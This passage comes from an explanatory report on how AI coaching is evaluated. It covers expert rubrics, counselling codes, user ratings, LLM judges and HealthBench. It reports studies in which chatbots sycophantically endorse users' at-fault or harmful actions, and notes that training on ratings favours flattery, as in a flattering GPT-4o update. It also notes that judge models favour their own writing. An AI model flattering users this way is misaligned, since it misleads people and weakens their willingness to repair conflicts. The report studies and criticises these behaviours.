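The rubric also assumes that people are speaking. The federation wants clients to do about 80% of the talking, but Alpina produced half of the words, partly because it kept summarizing and partly because people type shorter messages than they would speak. Several managers were clearly testing Alpina, and one criticized it for asking two questions at once. No manager mentioned anything like self-harm, so the ethics score doesn't show how Alpina would handle a crisis. Two of the three researchers have ties to commercial AI coaching companies.

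Professional bodies defend scoring the coach's behaviour rather than client outcomes by arguing that outcomes also depend on the client's readiness, motivation and circumstances, which may matter more than the coach's methods. This is a fair reason not to blame a coach when one client does badly. But if those factors do matter more, even an accurate score for the coach's behaviour will predict little about how any one client fares.

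### Reddit's best advice against GPT-4o and GPT-5

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did not require credentials of the people who rated advice in *When AI Gives Advice*. In two studies, they hired 210 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The raters reported working in jobs that involve advice, such as teaching, personnel, counselling or fitness training. The researchers call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply.

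In the first study, 161 raters judged replies to requests for help on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The researchers sampled 50 posts and collected four replies to each: the top-voted comment, another highly voted comment, and one reply each from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each rater saw two posts with all four replies, unlabelled and in random order. Raters scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as that it was likely to be effective and that it seemed tailored to the person. They then ranked the four replies, once for overall effectiveness and once for benefit over several months.

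Raters ranked both models above both Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered the long run. Kumar and colleagues also report that GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The differences were small. Raters ranked the two models about equally for overall effectiveness, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant. The result is a reasonable warning that a model can improve at mathematics without improving at advice, but the differences are too small to establish that GPT-4o was the better adviser.

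In a smaller check, three of the researchers rated replies to 20 later posts. They scored GPT-4o higher than the top Reddit comment for likely effectiveness (5.98 against 4.73), even though they also agreed more strongly that GPT-4o was trying to please instead of offering objective guidance (5.03 against 3.45).

Length may explain part of the preference. In the second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the replies to 25 posts. The original top Reddit comments averaged 113 words, and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. When the researchers asked a model to improve the Reddit comments with minimal edits, the edited comments averaged 317 words and ranked first for overall effectiveness. Reddit comments that a model edited strictly according to human raters' suggestions stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The researchers did not match the lengths, so we can't tell how much of the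 ranking is due to length and how much to better content.

One post came from a 31-year-old man who kept fit but had no job or close friends. The top comment, a single line, suggested that he become a fitness instructor and help people that way. GPT-4o offered five numbered suggestions, including setting small goals, keeping a routine and seeing a therapist. GPT-4o's list is more thorough, but the comment names a specific job. A rater can judge which reply looks more useful but can't tell from the text which one would have helped him.

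The blinding was also imperfect. Raters flagged about a fifth of the human comments as AI-generated and a far larger share of the models' replies, but they still preferred the models' replies.

### Good sentences, weaker teaching

Software coaching is well suited to testing expert judgement because a learner either can or cannot make a chart in Excel afterwards. Chen and colleagues recorded 72 sessions in which experienced users taught novices. They then asked 15 experts, three for each of five programs, to rank three things a coach could say at particular moments: the human coach's actual words, a reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plain prompt, and a reply from the same model after the researchers told it which coaching method the human used, such as explaining or diagnosing an error.

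The experts ranked the plain model's words below those of the human and the guided model. On separate scales, however, they rated the models about as relevant and correct as the human, and found only the plain model noticeably less natural. From these ratings alone, a reader might have expected a model to teach nearly as well as a person.

Chen and colleagues then had a model coach ten novices live, in 36 sessions. On average, they completed 13% of a test task before the coaching and 45% of a matching task afterwards. Learners with human coaches went from 33% to 88%. The comparison is rough because learners were not randomly assigned to human or model coaches, and the live coach was Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model than the one the experts had ranked. Human coaches could also draw on the learner's screen, which the model could not do.

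Even so, the live sessions exposed faults that experts could not have detected from a single utterance. The researchers counted 294 breakdowns, including 122 misreadings of the screen and 93 repetitions of an instruction that had already failed. One learner was looking for a button that did not exist while the model kept telling them to click it.

The researchers also looked at which coaching methods were associated with learning. Across 30 participants, those whose coach spent more time diagnosing problems improved more (a correlation of 0.69), and those whose coach gave more direct instruction improved less (−0.48). These figures pool human and model coaches. Since the humans taught better and gave less direct instruction, the pattern may partly reflect who was coaching rather than the method.

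### Counting what a counsellor does

Research on motivational interviewing has gone further than research on AI coaching in linking what a counsellor says to what clients do later. Its standard instrument is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, from CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, describes rating 20 minutes of a session in a single pass. *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* (Moyers, Rowell and colleagues, 2016) revised the instrument to add ratings of how the counsellor responds to the client's own language.

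Coders rate four things from 1 to 5: partnership, empathy, cultivating change talk (the client's arguments for changing), and softening sustain talk (her arguments for staying as she is). They also count ten behaviours, including questions, affirmations, attempts to persuade, and reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the client has said. "You're tired of being criticised" would be a simple reflection of the employee's story. "You wonder whether they will ever respect you there" is a complex reflection because it adds a meaning she has not stated.

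Coders use the counts to calculate the share of reflections that are complex and the ratio of reflections to questions. Twelve reflections and eight questions give a ratio of 1.5. The MIPAM researchers required a ratio above 1 and a median rating of 4 for adequate skill. Such thresholds rest on expert opinion, as *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* acknowledges, not on a known level at which clients start to improve.

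Counts of behaviours can be more reliable than overall ratings. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* used an earlier version of MITI and kept its behaviour counts, but discarded all five overall ratings because raters agreed too little. But counts are easy to inflate. Alpina lost marks with the coaching assessors for its constant summaries, yet a coder who counted them as reflections would have raised its ratio of reflections to questions.

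Do higher scores go with more change in clients? *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis of earlier studies on alcohol, drugs, gambling, diet and other behaviours. Those studies coded counsellors' behaviour, though not necessarily with MITI. Counsellors who used more of the approved methods heard much more change talk, but also more sustain talk, which the theory does not predict. A higher proportion of approved methods went with a slightly higher proportion of change talk, which in turn went with more change in behaviour. The total amount of change talk did not predict change in behaviour. The analysis also found no support for the theory's claims about empathy and the relationship between counsellor and client.

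If the counsellor's methods correlated with the client's talk at 0.2, and that talk correlated with the client's later behaviour at 0.2, the methods would correlate with behaviour at only 0.04 through this route. MITI also doesn't measure what the client says, which CASAA left out to keep the code short. The community trial's researchers cite studies in which MITI scores correlated with outcomes as expected, so the scores have some value. But they are much better evidence that a counsellor practised motivational interviewing than that a particular client changed.

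The code is also harder to apply to an AI coach, because coders need to know which change the coach should encourage. With a heavy drinker, everyone can agree that the change is drinking less. But the employee is asking the coach whether to resign, and coders would have to answer that question themselves before they could classify "I can't face another month there". They would have to call it change talk if resigning is the right goal and something else if it isn't.

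Evaluators can supply some of the facts that a transcript leaves out by having an actor play the client from a prepared case. In the *Virtual Standardized Patients* trial, trainees talked with standardised patients, people who play a patient in this way. Coders then rated the recordings without knowing what training each trainee had received. A developer could write a case for the employee in which she has missed two deadlines, but the actor mentions them only if the coach asks about her work. An expert who has read the case can then judge whether the coach's questions uncovered the important facts. The actor does not live with the results of the advice, however, so evaluators need real clients to measure its effect.

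## Do people's ratings of a coach show whether it helped them?

A client knows things that an expert reading the transcript can only guess. The employee with the resignation letter knows whether she felt understood, whether the coach's questions addressed what was really bothering her, and whether she could bring herself to ask for a transfer. Asking her takes seconds, and a popular product can collect more ratings in a day than a panel of experts could produce in a year. But when she rates the coach on Sunday night, she doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out, and she can never find out what she would have done without it.

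### Six signals that pass for satisfaction

Developers often use "satisfaction" for signals that measure different things.

| Signal | What it covers | What it can reveal | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One reply | Whether the reply struck her as right or wrong | Who bothers to click |
| Star rating | One conversation | Her overall impression | Her mood, and how freely she gives stars |
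| Intention to return | Future use | Whether she would bring it another problem | Habit, or having nobody else to ask |
| Time spent | Her behaviour | Whether she was willing to go on | Slow or confusing replies |
| Perceived helpfulness | The effect on her, as she sees it | Whether she found something she thinks she can use | Hearing what she hoped to hear |
| Working alliance | The relationship | Whether she trusts the coach and agrees with it on goals and tasks | How easily she trusts anyone |

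One client can give conflicting signals. The employee might click thumbs down when the coach asks about her savings, because the question spoils a plan she was enjoying. She might later give the conversation four stars, then never return because she took the advice and no longer needs a coach. A developer who counted only return visits would record the coaching as a failure.

Ratings that people volunteer also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Suppose a coach helps 600 of 1,000 users. If 5% of those it helped click thumbs up and 1% of the others click thumbs down, the developer sees 30 thumbs up and 4 thumbs down. The approval rate is then 88%, although the coach helped only 60% of its users. Asking a random sample of users for ratings avoids most of this problem if most of them answer.

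Time spent is harder to interpret than any of the ratings. The employee may stay for forty minutes because the conversation is helping, or because the coach keeps misunderstanding her and she has to repeat herself.

Working alliance has the longest research history of the six. Coaching researchers took the idea from psychotherapy and usually measure it with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that covers agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and the bond between client and coach. Because two of these are forms of agreement, a client could score the alliance highly even when an expert would fault the AI coach's advice. For example, if the coach accepts her plan to resign and helps to polish the letter, they agree on both the goal and the tasks.

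### Feeling heard

Only the client can report whether a reply made her feel heard, though an expert can rate its empathy. *The AI empathy paradox*, a summary on psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Wenger and colleagues, published in January 2026. Participants could receive an empathetic response from either a person or ChatGPT, and they chose the person 57% to 62% of the time. When they read actual responses, they rated ChatGPT's more highly. Even those who had said they preferred a human response found ChatGPT's more empathetic and better at making them feel heard.

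A developer who asked people which source they wanted would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked them to rate the replies. Ratings are the better measure of whether people felt heard, because they record an experience instead of a prediction. Feeling heard may also be a benefit in itself, and someone who writes to a coach after a humiliating week may want little else. But the employee also has a decision to make by the morning, and she could feel understood by a coach that gives her bad advice.

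### Agreeable advice about real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether clients' ratings of advice and its effects can move in opposite directions. They first measured how often chatbots side with the user, then how that agreement affects people.

The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. About 3,000 were general requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 were statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of replies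 that endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected it.

On the general advice questions, people's replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases. The human figure for those posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts where people had not sided with the user. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions on average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports rates from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers tested all eleven models between March and August 2025, so the figures do not describe the chatbots that people use now.

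### Is it 49% or 49 percentage points?

The most widely quoted result in the *Science* paper is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure should be 49 percentage points. An increase of 49% over the human rate of 39% would be only about 58%. On the general advice questions, the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94%, according to the preprint, and averaged 87%. That average is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* describes the 49 as an average over the advice questions and the Reddit posts, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points.

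These rates also leave out most of the replies. Human annotators could not agree on which replies were neutral and which implicitly endorsed the user, so Cheng and colleagues excluded both kinds from the main measure. On the advice questions, this removed between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. If we count every reply, GPT-4o clearly endorsed the user's action in 19% of cases, compared with 12% for people. It clearly rejected the action in 2%, compared with 19% for people. Much of the gap comes from how rarely GPT-4o disagreed, and an adviser can avoid disagreeing without flattering the user.

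### Trusted more, with less willingness to apologise

The second part of the *Science* paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the reply.

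In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite in both cases. The table shows the effect of the agreeing reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
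|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants whose adviser agreed with them also had more trust in its ability and honesty. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing their behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

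The preference for agreement was modest. Calculated from the published margins of error, and assuming two groups of 400 in the live chat, the standardised effect size (d) for quality is about 0.3. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one with the agreeing model would give the higher quality rating about 59% of the time. One client's rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the coach flattered her, but a developer who compared thousands of ratings would reliably pick the agreeable version.

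Developers can't use star ratings to find a fault that clients don't notice, and the participants did not seem to notice the bias. According to the preprint, 7% of those with the agreeing model and 8% of those with the disapproving one volunteered in their written comments that it was objective or unbiased.

One serious limit of the experiments is that they had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much agreement reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much disapproval increased it. Cheng and colleagues found that leading commercial models endorsed users about as often as the agreeing model in the experiments, so the comparison is still relevant to real products.

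The other limit is that apologising doesn't always benefit the person who does it. The employee would gain nothing from apologising to a manager who harasses her. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have had a good case, so some participants may have been right, and an apology from them would have been a mistake. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged the person asking to be at fault, but the participants had no stake in the outcome. All three experiments measured attitudes and intentions straight after the advice, so they can't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

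### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, report an experiment that did include an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee's (2026) Korean article about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings.

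People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart treat as a sign of mental effort. The default model had about the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort.

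A client's sense of having learned something is also a rating. The ranking of the challenging and validating chatbots would reverse depending on whether a developer asked "Did you enjoy this?" or "Did you learn anything?" If the coach is meant to improve the employee's ability to decide, the second question is more relevant, though it still doesn't measure that ability directly. She might write long messages to a challenging coach because she is thinking hard, or because she is annoyed and wants to defend herself. Neither the length of her messages nor her sense of having learned shows that she will handle the next decision better.

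### The AI coach that was a person

*Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025) compared the working alliance that clients formed with an AI coach and with a human one. The "AI coach" was a professional human coach who spoke through an animated avatar, a method called a Wizard of Oz experiment. This let Barger test how people might respond to a future AI with all the skills of a human coach.

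Participants each chose a personal goal and had one 60-minute session. Barger randomly assigned them to the avatar or to a coach they knew to be human, and they generally believed what they were told about the coach. The five professional coaches did not know which role they were playing. Barger expected clients to form a stronger alliance with the human coach, but both groups reported moderately high alliance, with no significant difference between them.

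The result suggests that people are willing to work with a coach they believe is a machine. It provides no evidence that any actual AI system can coach well enough to earn the same scores. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two alliances were equally strong.

One of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave a different result for shorter contact. The researchers had 801 people read the same kinds of AI-written reply but told some of them that a human wrote it. Those participants rated the reply 0.64 points higher for quality and were more willing to return. Yet the agreeing replies shifted people's views of the conflict just as much whether they believed the writer was a human or an AI. An hour of conversation may give clients enough experience of the coach to outweigh what they are told about it, although Barger's sessions also differed from the written replies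 in many other ways.

The alliance score may depend partly on the client. Barger cites studies suggesting that it reflects a client's general tendency to form satisfying relationships and barely changes over a series of sessions. If so, an employer comparing two coaches could be misled when one happens to serve more trusting staff. Random assignment, as in Barger's experiment, prevents this.

### Five days with the same adviser

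A rating also depends on when the developer asks for it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant filled in beforehand.

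Repeated exposure to the model affected how competent and useful participants thought it was, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect what participants disclosed and how receptive they were to advice, among other things.

Familiarity is a source of error when comparing coaches by their ratings. Suppose a firm adds a memory feature in March and finds in April that its regular users rate the coach differently. Their ratings might have changed anyway because they had used the coach for another month. The firm needs a comparison group of equally experienced users without the feature.

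The finding about exposure is less certain than the comparison between versions. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned personalisation, but everyone talked to a model every day, so there was no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without the conversations. The topic also changed daily, and the researchers excluded people who missed a session, who may have liked the model less than those who stayed. They planned the study to detect differences of about d = 0.3, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

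### What universities and therapists found

For decades, universities have used student evaluations to judge teachers. To check whether highly rated teachers produce more learning, researchers look at courses with many sections, where each section has its own teacher but all students take the same exam. They correlate each section's average rating with its average exam result. Comparing sections instead of individual students reduces the influence of generous raters.

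Early reviews of such studies found small to moderate positive correlations between ratings and learning, which reassured universities. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) reanalysed the evidence and found that these correlations came mainly from small studies. Large studies found little or no relationship, and the paper's updated analysis of all the studies found no significant correlation.

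Small studies can mislead in this way if researchers publish mainly the significant results. With 10 sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with 100 sections 0.2 is enough. The small studies that get published will therefore mostly be those that found a large correlation, often by luck. Early studies of AI coaching could have the same problem.

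The evidence from psychotherapy is more encouraging. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger et al., 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Patients with a stronger alliance did better on average, but alliance accounted for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.28 squared). Barger cites a meta-analysis of 27 coaching studies, covering 3,563 coaching processes, that also found a consistent positive relationship.

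The contrast may be partly due to who measures the outcome. An exam result does not depend on the student's opinion of the teacher. In therapy and coaching, the client often reports both the alliance and the improvement, so a client's cheerfulness or gratitude can raise both scores. Early improvement can also strengthen the alliance, so that the outcome partly causes the rating. The correlation in therapy is too consistent to dismiss, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to a good relationship.

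### Why a positive correlation is not a reason to maximise the rating

Even if clients who rate an AI coach highly tend to benefit more, a developer who changes the coach in a way that raises its ratings won't necessarily increase the benefit. An invented example with two clients and two coaches shows why.

| Client | Coach | Her rating | Her benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Agreeable | 9 | 6 |
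| Trusting | Challenging | 8 | 7 |
| Guarded | Agreeable | 5 | 2 |
| Guarded | Challenging | 4 | 3 |

Across the four rows, ratings and benefit have a correlation of 0.88. Yet each client rates the agreeable coach one point higher and benefits one point less from it. The correlation arises because the trusting client rates everything higher and also benefits more from any coach. In real data, other events in people's lives would weaken the correlation, perhaps to the 0.28 found in therapy, but the agreeable coach would still be the worse choice for both clients.

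The same thing can happen when the developer compares coaches instead of clients. Suppose that:

rating = usefulness + flattery

benefit = usefulness − ½ × flattery + luck

If existing coaches differ a lot in usefulness and only a little in flattery, the better-rated ones will usually be more useful. With independent variances of 4 for usefulness, 1 for flattery and 23 for luck, the correlation between rating and benefit is 0.30. If the developer then makes his coach more flattering by 2 units, its rating rises by 2 and the benefit to clients falls by 1. The correlation was accurate for the existing coaches, which differed mainly in usefulness, but it doesn't predict what happens when he changes only the flattery.

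A correlation of 0.30 is still of some use for choosing among existing coaches. If the relationship is linear, a coach rated one standard deviation above average can be expected to provide 0.3 standard deviations more benefit than average. This inference becomes much less reliable once someone changes the coach to raise its rating. Training models on users' ratings, as OpenAI did before the flattering GPT-4o update, therefore carries a risk that only collecting them does not.

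The developer can test whether a change helps by running a randomised trial of the old and new versions and collecting both clients' ratings and their scores on the written decision exercise. If the new version makes more clients feel understood that evening but lowers their scores, the change has made the coach more popular but worse at teaching the skill it was supposed to teach.

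## Can a language model do the rating?

An expert needs several minutes to read the employee's conversation about resigning and mark it against a rubric. A language model can do it in seconds, so a developer could rate thousands of conversations after every change to the coach. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. The speed is useful only if the judge's scores agree with something the developer cares about, such as experts' marks, clients' experience or what happens to clients later.

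### From transcript to score

Most LLM judges are ordinary language models with a special prompt. Srinivas and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge. It explains that the coach is trying to help the user find a goal and then recommend how to pursue it. It then defines one criterion, supplies the transcript, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 "from the User perspective". The model writes out its reasoning before giving the score. The researchers repeat this for each criterion in each conversation.

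Small choices in the prompt can change the scores. This prompt describes a good coach as someone who ends with a recommendation, which may lower the score of a coach that leaves the employee to work out her own plan. The model's written reasons help a developer catch some mistakes, such as credit for a question that the coach never asked. But the model generates those reasons too, and they may not reflect what determined the score.

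A judge can also compare two replies and pick the better one. This avoids having to decide what a score of 4 means, but it produces only a ranking, so one reply will win even if both give the employee the wrong notice period.

### Length, position and familiar style

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested chatbots as judges and described three biases that researchers still have to guard against. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. When they compare answers, their choice can depend on which one comes first. They may also favour text that resembles their own. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) cites several studies that found LLM judges biased or inconsistent. In one of them, by Panickssery and colleagues, models recognised and favoured their own writing.

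Position bias is the easiest to correct. The developer runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies the second time, and counts a win only if the same reply wins both times. To control for length, the developer can give both coaches the same word limit. This is worth doing with human raters too, since the people who compared Reddit advice with GPT-4o's also ranked the longest replies first.

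A preference for familiar style is harder to remove. Using a judge from a different company helps, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so their models may prefer the same style. If an AI coach and its judge both favor numbered lists of five suggestions, the judge will rate such a list highly even when the employee needed one question about her savings.

### Five coaches and three kinds of rater

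The most direct test of an LLM judge on coaching is the Google study by Srinivas and colleagues. They built five health coaches on Gemini 1.5 Pro and compared the same model's scores with those of clients and experts. One coach, the directive one, had only a short prompt. Each of the other four combined one of two sets of instructions with one of two conversation flows.

The base instructions told the coach to ask questions before recommending anything. The expert instructions, which drew on interviews with 11 human coaches, told the coach to find out the client's goal, her reasons for it and her constraints, and to make her feel heard. In the interrogative flow, extra calls to the model checked after each message whether the coach should ask a follow-up question or had enough information to make a recommendation. The facilitative flow replaced the check for follow-up questions with one for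 whether the conversation had reached a good conclusion, so coaches using it made recommendations sooner and could recognize when to end the conversation.

Each of 31 users picked a problem that mattered to them, such as too much screen time, and discussed it with all five coaches in random order. This produced 155 conversations. After each one, the user answered 19 questions on a 1-to-5 scale. The questions came from four instruments covering usability, working alliance, motivational interviewing and goal setting. At the end, users ranked the coaches.

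About two-thirds of users ranked a facilitative coach first. The facilitative coach with expert instructions came first or second for 61% of users, the one with base instructions for 58%, and the directive coach for 42%. The figures for the two interrogative coaches were 35% and 3%, but the 3% belongs to the coach with base instructions in one passage of the paper and to the coach with expert instructions in another. The second version is fairly clearly right, because the tables show the interrogative coach with expert instructions in last place on all 11 qualities that users ranked separately. Users also cut short 71% of their conversations with it.

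That coach had detailed instructions to be encouraging and to make users feel heard, yet users also ranked it last for encouragement and empathy. It kept asking questions, and some users felt the conversation was one-sided.

Three of the human coaches then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same 19 questions, and the researchers averaged their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as an LLM judge, also read the transcripts and answered the questions. The table shows the intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

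| Instrument | Experts and users | Judge and users | Judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working alliance | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational interviewing | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The judge's ratings were closest to users' ratings on the goal-setting questions. These ask, for example, whether the coach helped to define a specific goal and a timeline, which any careful reader can check in the transcript. However, users' answers to these questions did not predict their satisfaction once the researchers accounted for the other questions. Users tended to be more satisfied when the coach had a realistic and engaging personality and handled feedback well, and when they became more confident about changing.

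The experts did no better than the judge on motivational interviewing. Two of the four questions are about whether the coach showed belief in the user's ability and whether it made the user feel confident. Both human and model raters have to guess at the answers.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the judge because it gave a single rating, while averaging three experts removes some of their individual errors. The judge may also have scored one usability question in reverse. Users gave a high score if they agreed that the coach "failed to recognize a lot of my inputs", so a high score meant a bad coach, but the judge's prompt reserved a 5 for conversations that met the criterion perfectly. The judge's agreement on that question was −0.39 with users and −0.50 with experts, which a reversed scale seems to explain better than poor judgement.

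Google's much newer models may do better than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But even a better model has no way to detect which users score generously, and that lowers any outsider's agreement with users' ratings. Those ratings are also not the same as benefit, so a judge that disagrees with them may still be right about quality. The study is good evidence that a developer could not have used this judge instead of asking clients about their experience.

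### Asking the questions that experts use

A developer can try to improve a judge by asking it better questions. Hallmen and André tested this on 195 recorded conversations in which German students practised counselling. In 57, medical students talked to a patient about a tick bite, and in 53 they advised a parent hesitant about vaccinating a baby. In the other 85, trainee teachers talked to parents. Actors or fellow students played the patients and parents, and an expert gave each student an overall mark from 1 to 5.

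Four LLM judges scored each transcript. Two scored general qualities, such as empathy and clarity. The other two used questions based on the instruments experts use to assess medical students, including whether the student named the patient's feelings and offered support. The researchers then trained a statistical model on two of the three sets to predict the expert's overall mark from these scores, and tested it on the third.

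They measured success with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The four judges together reached 0.52. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, the judges would put two randomly chosen students in the same order as the expert about 68% of the time. For a single model, questions based on the experts' instruments raised ρ from 0.32 to 0.42. Part of that gain could have come from asking more questions, since the two prompts also differed in number of questions and length.

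A ρ of 0.52 is respectable given that two experts marking the same student gave exactly the same mark less than half the time. In the two medical sets, the judges agreed with the expert at least as well as the people who had played the patient did.

But a judge that ranks conversations well can still be wrong about whether they are good enough. The average prediction was 3.28 for students whom experts had marked 2, and 3.94 for those marked 5. A developer who set the pass mark at 3 would pass most of the weak students. Hallmen and André recommend using the predictions to decide which sessions to review first, rather than as marks. An AI coaching firm could likewise have experts read the conversations that the judge ranks lowest.

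The results may not carry over to AI coaches. The conversations were all simulated, and the students were all human and from one university. Techniques such as paraphrasing also raise scores on the instruments, but a chatbot can overdo them, as Alpina did with its summaries.

### HealthBench and criteria for a single conversation

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, leaves less for the judge to decide. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model under test must answer. For each conversation, physicians listed what an answer should include or avoid and assigned each item points, with negative points for harmful content. A language model, GPT-4.1 at the time of release, then checks the answer against one item at a time. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

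A similar list for the employee might give 6 points for asking about her savings, 4 for telling her to check her notice period, and −8 for telling her to resign tomorrow. A reply that only asks about her savings scores 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. One that does both useful things but also tells her to resign tomorrow scores (6 + 4 − 8) ÷ 10, or 20%. The judge only has to recognise whether the reply asked about money, which is much easier than deciding what good coaching is.

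The people who write the list now have to make the difficult judgements. Physicians can often agree that an answer about chest pain must mention emergency care, but coaches would argue about whether an answer should lose 8 points for saying that the employee should resign, or gain 5 if her manager is harassing her. A list written in advance also gives no credit for good ideas, and no penalty for harms, that nobody expected.

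When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% on it and GPT-4o scored 32%. Those models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. HealthBench also grades only the next reply, not the whole conversation.

### A grateful ending at a crisis line

A judge can assess how the client seems to feel at the end of a conversation instead of what the counsellor does. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, used this approach at Crisis Text Line, a free American service where volunteers text with people in distress. They wanted to predict which volunteers would improve with experience, so they needed to score a very large number of conversations.

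The judge, a small open model from Google, read only the last six turns of a conversation and rated its ending from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the person in distress had withdrawn or left, and a 5 meant they seemed supported and calmer. To check the scores, one of the researchers read 50 pairs of conversations and guessed which conversation in each pair had ended better. The guesses matched the judge's scores in 47 pairs (94%). Privacy rules kept outside raters from seeing the messages.

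The test was easier than the agreement rate suggests, because the conversations in each pair differed by at least two points on the judge's scale. A judge that could not tell a 3 from a 4 might still have passed. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. The judge was also compared with a single reader who helped design the study, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a panel.

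The researchers also used an automatic check, which looked for the standard messages volunteers learn to send when someone seems to have left, such as a remark that they haven't heard from the person in a while. Of the conversations with these messages, 94% scored 3 or lower, but so did about 48% of those in the researchers' main sample. The correlation between the two signals, a moderate 0.47, is therefore more informative.

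There is stronger evidence that the scores reflect something about the volunteers. Crisis Text Line assigns people to volunteers at random, so no volunteer gets easier cases on average. Nguyen and colleagues took each volunteer's first 50 conversations and compared the average score of the odd-numbered ones with that of the even-numbered ones. The correlation across volunteers was 0.45, so some volunteers consistently got better endings than others.

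A correlation of 0.45 between averages of 25 conversations implies, by a standard formula, a correlation of only about 0.03 between two single conversations. Nearly all the variation in individual scores therefore came from the people in distress, chance and the judge's errors. A firm that compared two AI coaches on a few dozen conversations each would have the same problem.

Calming someone down is a reasonable aim for a crisis line, where one conversation may be the only chance to help, but it is much less suitable for coaching. If the employee thanks the coach warmly and says she feels ready to hand in her resignation letter, a judge that rates how conversations end would give this one a 5. The score would accurately reflect her mood that evening, but it wouldn't measure whether she should have resigned. Nguyen and colleagues call their measure narrow and suggest follow-up surveys as further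 evidence.

### When the same model writes the plans and marks them

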